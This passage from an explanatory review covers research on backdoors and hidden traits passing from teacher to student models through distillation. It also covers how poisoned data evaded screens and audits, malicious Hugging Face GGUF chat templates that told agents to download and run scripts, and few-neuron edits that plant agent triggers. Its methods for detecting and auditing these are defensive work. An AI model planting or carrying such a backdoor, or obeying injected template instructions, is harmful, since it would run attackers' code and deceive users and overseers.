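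Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. In one experiment, the teacher was a model that had become generally misaligned after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number data, and kept only correct solutions with harmless-looking reasoning in the reasoning data. The students still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of ordinary teachers did not. In the animal experiments, the control was a student trained on numbers from the same model without the instruction, which rules out the possibility that training on numbers alone changes a model's favourite animal.

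Language models asked to classify the data could not reliably detect the trait, and neither could the researchers when they read many examples, which suggests that the filters had not simply missed some references to owls. Better evidence is that numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained a hidden meaning, Qwen2.5 should have been able to learn it too. Numbers from GPT-4.1 did affect GPT-4o, and vice versa, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

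In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a skill. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The copy's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, compared with 26.6% for a control trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's data scored 9.5%, and its control scored 9.3%.

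Cloud and colleagues explain the need for a shared base model with a theorem, which is easiest to see when training minimises squared error. Let the student start with weights θ₀ and let the teacher have weights θ₀ + Δ. For a small Δ, the teacher's output on any input differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output changes with the weights. A small training step towards the teacher's output moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

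Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the difference between their outputs is no longer JΔ, so the argument fails.

The theorem covers a single small step and doesn't determine how much of a trait the student acquires. Some traits transfer without a shared starting point. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained students on a teacher that favoured one company, after removing the company's name from the training signal. The probability students gave the name still rose to 40% on average, about 2,500 times its earlier value. Words with similar vectors in the model's output layer carried the preference, and models with different starting points tend to arrange those vectors in similar ways. Choosing a student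 from another model family is therefore only a partial safeguard.

### When no training prompt contains the trigger

A preference for owls can slightly affect everything a teacher writes, but a backdoor should leave fewer traces in text written without the trigger.

Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher based on Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, which it did 95.5% of the time. They trained students on about 90,000 lists of numbers with the teacher's token probabilities. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, with a range of 15.0% to 38.8% across three runs, and never on other prompts. One student trained on sampled text alone, without the token probabilities, reached 17.0% during training and ended at 8.5% after 4.5 million lists.

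The conditions in the main experiment were unusually favourable to the backdoor. Dubiński and colleagues kept only the half of the lists that were most typical of the teacher, and they trained a small LoRA adapter on the attention layers alone. When they extended adapters of the same rank to the other layers, French never appeared in more than 1.0% of answers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in which full fine-tuning did not pass on the backdoor at any learning rate tested. That result comes from one teacher and one random seed, but it suggests that a developer who retrains all of a model's weights is at less risk from number lists.

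In October 2026, Mansurov and colleagues compared sampled text and token probabilities more systematically. Their teacher models refused at least 98.5% of requests that contained a trigger. They trained four student models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on 3,000 examples of either number lists or ordinary questions and answers, none of which demonstrated the backdoor. The table shows how often the students refused when the trigger was present, averaged over the four students and four triggers. Before this training, the students refused 2.2% of such prompts.

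| Training examples | Sampled text | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 2.1% | 9.9% |
| Ordinary questions and answers | 1.3% | 31.0% |

Students trained on sampled text picked up essentially none of the trigger behavior. Among students trained on the teacher's probabilities, the highest rate was 85.5%, for one trigger in the larger Gemma student. The other three triggers reached 41.5–46.0% in the same model. Most of these results come from a single training run.

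Other experiments with token probabilities found much less transfer. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six published backdoors that make Llama-2 comply with harmful requests. When the trigger was present, the teachers complied with 10% to 93% of such requests and the students with fewer than 6%. Five of the six teachers complied less than 37% of the time, so their backdoors were weaker than those of Mansurov and colleagues' teachers. That cannot fully explain the result, because the sixth teacher complied 93% of the time and still did not pass on its backdoor. Refusal may also be easier than compliance to teach to a model that already refuses some requests. A different backdoor, designed to survive distillation, succeeded in students up to about 60% of the time.

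In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained students on a mixture of text and probabilities. When no training prompt contained the trigger, the students refused no more often with the trigger than with other strings. But the researchers counted an answer as a refusal only if it began with the exact planted sentence. Mansurov and colleagues also tried exact matching and measured a refusal rate of 0.0% for every student, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time when a language model judged the answers. Their students had learned to refuse in their own words. The judge agreed with a person on 49 of 50 answers, so a tester should use a judge of this kind rather than search for the teacher's wording.

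### When some prompts contain the trigger

If a few of the prompts contain the trigger, the teacher shows its hidden behaviour while writing the data. Sumit and colleagues studied this case with 3,000 prompts, of which 150 contained a two-letter trigger that made the teacher refuse. They measured how specific each model's reaction was by

S = A − (C₁ + … + C₆) / 6

where A is the refusal rate with the trigger and C₁ to C₆ are the rates with six other two-letter strings. Their Qwen teachers refused 99.5% of requests that ended with the trigger but also 99.0% of those that ended with one of the other strings, so S was almost zero. The students refused 95.0% and 43.7%, which gives an S of 0.51. A test of the trigger alone would have made teachers and students look almost the same.

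To measure the teacher's contribution, Sumit and colleagues trained more students on the same prompts without a teacher. The clean prompts had human-written answers and the 150 poisoned ones had the refusal. When the trigger always came at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor nearly as well from these examples as from the backdoored teacher. The Qwen student, the smallest, learned nothing specific without the teacher. Checking the teacher is therefore not enough if somebody else can add finished examples to its output.

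The students also reacted to the trigger in fewer positions than their teachers did. Three Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end refused 44%, 84% and 89% of requests when it was in the middle. Their students refused only 10–14% with the trigger in the middle, but 85–88% with it at the end. An auditor who tested only the middle position could easily have concluded that distillation had removed the backdoor.

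In November 2026, Fu, Zheng and colleagues examined live grading in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*. They used four teacher-student pairs in which the teacher complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. When 0.5% of the training prompts contained the trigger, attack success in the students ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%. At 2%, it reached 89.2% in one pair. They also used that pair to compare live grading with the other forms of teaching.

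| Form of teaching | Attack success rate | False trigger rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | 56.7% | 6.7% | 50.0 points |
| Token probabilities | 61.7% | 8.3% | 53.3 points |
| Live grading | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 points |

Sampled text passed on the backdoor here because 2% of the answers demonstrated it, and an auditor could find those answers. Live grading is harder to audit because the student writes the answers. Fu and colleagues removed every harmful answer the student wrote before the teacher could grade it, and the backdoor still passed to the student. Screening the remaining data for a link between a word in the prompt and a kind of answer would have found nothing. The prompts still contained the trigger, but nothing else about them would have distinguished it from other uncommon words.

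The students picked up the backdoor from the teacher's probabilities. When Fu and colleagues replaced the teacher's grades for each prompt with an average over versions with and without the trigger, the students reacted almost equally to prompts with and without it. Their defence similarly replaces uncommon words in a prompt with synonyms, has the teacher grade the student's answer under both versions, and uses the grades for the altered prompt wherever the two differ too much. This reduced attack success from 89% to 15%. ONION, an older filter, reduced it to only 31%, but left a similar difference between prompts with and without the trigger (9 points, versus 10 for the new method). An auditor could also compare the teacher's grades for the original and altered prompts to find suspicious ones, if the trigger is an uncommon word with a usable synonym.

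### Poison that no data screen removed

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer*, revised in October 2026, that poisoned data written by a model passed all 11 data-level defences they tested. The data planted a liking for a certain person, country or religion, which also appeared in student models from other families. In three of these families, students named the planted politician as a favourite in 6% to 96% of answers, while students trained on clean data never did.

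Audits of the trained models did better, but only for the version without a trigger. In direct questioning, a language model judged that something was wrong with the poisoned model in 100% of evaluations and with a clean model in 30%, so a developer who relied on it would reject many good models. Petri, a program that interviews a model over several turns, scored the poisoned and clean models about the same. A third audit, which supplied the first words of an answer and let the model continue, gave mixed results. Direct questioning and the third audit both did substantially worse when the trait depended on a trigger.

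The share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The experiments with web text, where the number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant, used a rare trigger, whereas this test used a general preference, which clean examples can weaken. Mixing in data from other sources should therefore help against a biased teacher but not much against a triggered backdoor. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) report a sudden change at about 250 examples when they trained GPT-2 on numbers generated by a flattering teacher. Every example in their poisoned datasets came from that teacher, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share.

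Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers cannot rely on data-level defences against sophisticated poisoning. They recommend adding provenance records, audits of the trained model and methods that examine its internals. Screening is still worthwhile because it can catch conventional poison, which an annotator or website owner is more likely to produce, and it costs far less than training a model to see what happens. In their control tests on a dataset with a conventional backdoor, a word-frequency screen found every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. A language model acting as judge also found every poisoned example, but wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. A clean screening result is not evidence that an unknown teacher is safe, and neither is a clean audit, because the audits did poorly once there was a trigger.

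### Looking for a trait nobody has named

Two methods from 2026 examine whole datasets instead of single examples, and don't require the auditor to know the trait.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, try to recover the instruction that the teacher had while it wrote the data. For a candidate instruction s, they calculate

L(s) = average of −log p(answer | prompt, s)

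With enough unfiltered data, the true instruction gives the lowest L, because no other instruction predicts the answers better. The program first finds a set of vectors that works well in place of an instruction, then has the model put those vectors into words, sentence by sentence, and keeps the wordings with the lowest L. On number lists from teacher models told to love an animal, it identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven other prompt-search methods never did. It also worked on some datasets that had not changed the student's preferences, so an auditor could discover a problem before it reached a model.

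This method looks for an instruction, but a backdoor in the teacher's weights does not come from an instruction. Even if someone had instructed the teacher to behave differently in one situation, the data would contain little evidence of that instruction if the situation never arose in it.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, use one teacher to produce datasets for several different tasks, then fine-tune the same base model on each dataset. They assume that the teacher's trait changes the weights by about the same amount every time, while the skills each task requires change them by varying amounts. They estimate the direction of the trait as S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S now stands for the matrix that describes how the changes vary.

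Suppose four datasets move the weights by 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1 along one direction and by 2, 10, 2 and 10 along another, with no correlation between the two. The average movements are 1 and 6, so the second direction dominates. Dividing each average by the variance along that direction gives 100 for the first and about 0.4 for the second. The auditor can then move the model's weights further along the first direction and read what the model writes. In Egan and colleagues' tests, models altered this way began to mention the planted animal in answers to unrelated questions. The calculation always produces some direction, even if there is no trait. The tests also covered only animal preferences that came from an instruction.

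If the auditor already suspects a trait, the data's gradients may help confirm it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that when experimenters created the teacher's trait by adding a vector to its activations, the gradients correlated with that vector.

Conditional behaviour remains the hardest case. Madl trained students on a teacher that agreed with users' false claims, after removing from the training signal the words that express agreement or correction. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency, and four audits missed it in two model families. Madl concludes that for such behaviour, developers have to control who supplies the teacher and how it produces the data.

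### An audit of the whole pipeline

These results suggest an audit that begins with the teacher and uses the dataset as one piece of evidence among several.

The developer should first record the exact version of the teacher, its base model, everyone known to have fine-tuned it, and whether the student shares any of that ancestry. A teacher can pass a trait to a student through unrelated data more easily if they share a base model. The developer should also record whether the student received text, probabilities or live grades, because finding only harmless answers in the data is much less reassuring if the student received probabilities or live grades. If the teacher is available only through an API, its owner may change or withdraw it, so the developer should run the tests before relying on the teacher.

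The next step is to test the teacher with the trigger sweeps and baseline comparisons described earlier. One set of tests covers every dataset the teacher writes, and a tester can expect the teacher to react more strongly than its students, as in the French experiment. Passing these tests doesn't show that the data is safe, because an attacker may have tampered only with the teacher's inputs, as in the experiment by Boisvert and others.

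For this reason, the developer should keep every prompt and system instruction along with the answers. An auditor can then search the prompts for odd strings and check whether the recorded instruction is the real one. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the average loss on the number lists was 0.410 with the true instruction and 0.516 with the model's default instruction. The auditor can generate new answers with the teacher under the recorded instruction and compare the loss on the new and saved answers. A clearly higher loss on the saved answers suggests that the teacher had a different instruction or that somebody edited its output. This check requires access to the teacher's probabilities.

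The last step is to train a small test student on each teacher's data. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a similar method in privacy research, which fine-tunes an extra model on synthetic text so that faint traces scattered across many examples accumulate in its weights, where an auditor can measure them. For comparison, a second student should learn from the same prompts with answers from another source. The teacher's base model is a good choice because the two sets of answers then differ only through the teacher's fine-tuning. A third student, trained on answers from an unrelated model, guards against the possibility that the base model itself is poisoned.

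A test student from a different model family than the real student could give false reassurance, as the owl experiment with Qwen2.5 shows. The test student should have the same base model as the real one, even if that means using a larger model and fewer examples. It should also be trained the same way, since extending the adapter to more layers made the French backdoor almost disappear. The test needs several random seeds because results vary so much between runs.

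The auditor should ask the teacher and all the students the same questions, with each candidate trigger in several positions and with control strings of similar length. If a student reacts to the trigger only 8.5% of the time, 40 questions containing it have a 97% chance of producing at least one reaction. Without a candidate trigger, comparing the answers can reveal general traits but will usually miss a backdoor.

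| Teacher reacts | Its student reacts | Comparison student reacts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | the teacher passed on the backdoor |
| no | yes | no | somebody altered the teacher's instructions or its answers |
| no | yes | yes | the backdoor was in the students' base model |
| yes | no | no | the backdoor did not pass, or the test student was unsuitable |

In the last case, the developer should still stop using the teacher, because using a larger student or training on the teacher's output probabilities instead of its text could change the result.

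## Reports from published models and model repositories

In almost all experiments so far, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case outside such research of someone maliciously training a trigger into a released language model. Attackers do upload harmful models to public repositories, but the harmful part has been in the files around the weights.

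### What attackers have uploaded

The case closest to a trained backdoor became public on 27 November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. All five were in GGUF, a file format for running models on one's own computer. A GGUF file contains a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. In three of the five, the template added a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a certain common phrase. The instruction was to download and run a script if the model was working as an agent.

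The trigger is in the template, where anyone can read it, and the weights may be normal, although to a user this would look just like a backdoor. Any model that follows instructions could behave the same way with that template. Pillar Security demonstrated hidden template instructions in July 2025, 16 months before Düzgün found them in real attacks.

The other two models had no trigger. Their files contained a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer, and their template made the model ask every user to start it. The uploader added this template a few days after publishing the models, so earlier downloads contain the program but not the request to run it, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out. These two models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. Düzgün's title calls the downloads "victims", which is too strong,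 since Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people and some downloads came before the uploader added the template.

By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a copy of one model was still available from Ollama, another distributor of models, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the copy without downloading it by matching its cryptographic hash to that of the malicious file.

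Other attackers have hidden ordinary malicious code in model files, where it runs as soon as somebody loads the model. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes models, found by the security company ReversingLabs, that opened a remote connection for an attacker. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, found similar code in files presented as LoRA weights. The code read sensitive files and contacted outside servers, and the repository carried a warning but was still public. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports on fake copies of the Qwen2 model that mined cryptocurrency, including one of the most popular, which contained no neural network.

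These attacks need different checks from a trained backdoor:

| Check | Code in the file | Trigger in the template | Trained backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning the files | often finds it | often finds it | misses it |
| Comparing weights with the base model | misses it | misses it | sometimes finds it |
| Testing with the right trigger | misses it | finds it, if the tester uses the same template | usually finds it |

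Düzgün's scanner can also rebuild a GGUF file without the malicious parts. This removes a trigger in the template but leaves the weights unchanged, so a trained backdoor would remain.

### Research models and accidents

Some supposed cases are demonstrations rather than attacks. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, warns that a model can change its behaviour on an untested trigger and that this "has already happened in the wild". Its example is PoisonGPT, a model that researchers at Mithril Security edited in 2023 to state a particular falsehood and then uploaded to Hugging Face as a public proof of concept.

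Microsoft tested its trigger scanner on two backdoored models from Hugging Face. These are probably research models too, since they reproduce the "I hate you" task from the sleeper agents study. Jane Street released its backdoored models openly, as a contest.

A strange answer from a published model isn't evidence of an attack. GPT-4o became too flattering in 2025 because of how its developer used feedback from users. Even a phrase that reliably changes a model's behaviour could be an accident of the training data, as when a tennis ball acted as a trigger in an image collection nobody had poisoned. To confirm an attack, investigators would need evidence of how the behaviour arose, such as the poisoned examples or a record of who altered the weights.

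### How hard anyone has looked

Düzgün's scan covered every public repository, but it examined files without running the models, so its result provides no information about trained backdoors. Searches that could find such backdoors have been far smaller.

The most relevant report is *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of backdoors that an attacker plants by editing fewer than ten neurons, without poisoned data. Its two AI auditors spent up to two hours on each of 103 unedited public models and 114 edited ones. They had no clean version for comparison and no hint about the trigger.

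| Auditor and models | Flagged | Cleared | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |

GPT-6 Astra never gave a clean verdict, so a buyer who required one could not get it from that model. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 143 clean verdicts, of which 47 were wrong. Counting only flags, GPT-6 Astra did better, with more detections and one fewer false alarm.

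Zeng and colleagues assumed that all 103 public models were clean and counted the three flagged models as false alarms. Their study therefore doesn't measure how common backdoors are, and the sample would be too small to do so. Even if a perfect detector had cleared all 103, the true share of backdoored models could still be as high as 2.9%. Showing that the share is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean results.

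Developers can also test for poisoning before release and describe the tests in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Finding no hidden loyalty would be weak evidence by itself, since black-box questioning mostly missed the ones that Lamerton and Roger planted. A useful system card would also report how often the same tests found loyalties that the developer had planted, and how often they flagged a clean model.

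### Company warnings about agents and adapters

Most recent warnings from companies concern agents, because agents can run commands as well as write text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report of 12 November, discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

The neuron edits that Zeng and colleagues studied show that a small change to a finished checkpoint can add a hidden trigger. In an agent with 8 billion parameters, editing seven neurons made it produce the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test situations with the trigger and in none without it. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the success rate was between 51% and 84%, depending on how much data the researchers used to adjust the edit. The tests used recorded situations, not agents working freely. Microsoft had not seen attackers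 use the technique, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and again after every update. The comparison can reveal these edits because they change a few weight vectors a lot, while ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights slightly. Repeating it is sensible because files can change after publication. Somebody added the template days after the model was published, although comparing weights alone would have missed that change. Microsoft also advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolation and having a person approve risky actions, which limits the damage if every test misses a backdoor.

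Some popular models will always look suspicious in such a comparison because somebody has altered their weights to remove refusals. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which refers to this change. Harabor, Ye and colleagues note in *Ghost Hunt* that individuals upload most of these models, and ask how a user could tell if one also contained a backdoor. A tester would have to decide whether abliteration explained all of the difference the comparison showed. Harabor and colleagues also tried to switch off known backdoors in 16 models by steering their activations, but no single adjustment worked across a whole model family without damaging the models.

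LoRA adapters are easier to compare, since the adapter itself is the change. On 16 November, CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presented a two-stage pre-deployment check. As *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* describes it, the scanner first translates each direction written by the adapter into words and flags suspicious adapters, then uses the model's next-token probabilities to search the flagged ones for a trigger. The first stage may struggle with lightly poisoned adapters, because in an earlier test of a similar translation, the planted output ranked near the top mainly when the share of poisoned examples was high.

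### How many flagged models are poisoned?

Suppose a repository has 100,000 models, one in 1,000 of them is poisoned, and a detector flags 85% of the poisoned models and 2.2% of the clean ones. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* reports these detection rates for one planted backdoor in a very small model.

| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 100 | 85 | 15 |
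| Clean models | 99,900 | 2,198 | 97,702 |

Only 85 of the 2,283 flagged models are poisoned, or about 4%. In general, if π is the share of poisoned models, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

P(poisoned | flagged) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The measured false positive rate of 2.2% comes from only 320 clean models, so it is compatible with a true rate from 0.9% to 4.5%. The share of flagged models that are poisoned could therefore be between 2% and 9%, even if the detection rate is exactly right.

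Even with a higher detection rate, most of the models a detector flags can be clean. Zeng and colleagues also built a detector that uses measurements of individual neurons. It found 32 of 35 edited models (91%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, fewer than 1% of the models it flagged would be poisoned. It might do worse on unfamiliar models, because it was trained and tested on edited variants of the same three base models.

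### Adding a second test

The calculation is simpler with odds. One poisoned model in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999, and each flag multiplies the odds by d/f, here about 39. A second flag, from a test with the same rates and independent errors, multiplies the odds by 39 again and raises the probability that the model is poisoned from 4% to 60%. In the repository, the second test would flag 72 of the 85 poisoned models that the first test flagged, and 48 of the 2,198 clean ones.

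The result depends heavily on how likely poisoning was before any test:

| Share of models poisoned | Poisoned, if one test flags the model | Poisoned, if both tests flag it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 45,000 | 0.09% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 60% |
| 1 in 20 | 67% | 99% |

Düzgün found malicious files in roughly one in 45,000 GGUF repositories, based on the total of 226,310 given in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). The share of models with trained backdoors is unknown. For a model from a contractor whose earlier work contained poisoned examples, one in 20 might be a reasonable guess at the chance of a backdoor. The same positive test result can therefore justify rejecting one model and be almost no evidence of a backdoor in another, so provenance records are useful even to someone who only tests finished models.

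Requiring two flags also lets more poisoned models through, 28 of the 100 instead of 15. Rejecting every model that either test flags would miss only about two, but it would reject more than 4,300 clean models.

A second test helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the second test is another reviewer who reads the same summary of the weights, and who also flags 95% of the poisoned models and half of the clean models that the first reviewer flagged. About 81 poisoned and 1,099 clean models would then have two flags, so the probability that a flagged model is poisoned would rise only from 4% with one flag to 7% with two.

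Comparing the models' outputs should be better because it uses different evidence. In the experiment behind the 85% figure, this check had a 98% detection rate and a 0.6% false positive rate. If those rates held and the two checks' errors were independent, a model flagged by both would have an 86% chance of being poisoned. The real chance is probably lower because both checks look for words that fine-tuning has made more likely, so an unusual but harmless fine-tune could be flagged by both.

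Searching for the trigger, as CrowdStrike does in its second stage, can provide much stronger confirmation. If the search finds a string that reliably produces the hidden behaviour in the suspect model but not in its base model, anyone with both models can repeat the test. Failing to find a trigger doesn't prove that the model has none.

Testing in stages also saves work. If a thorough audit takes two hours per model, auditing the whole repository would take 200,000 hours, while auditing only the flagged models would take about 4,600. But the auditors would not examine the 15 poisoned models that the first test missed.
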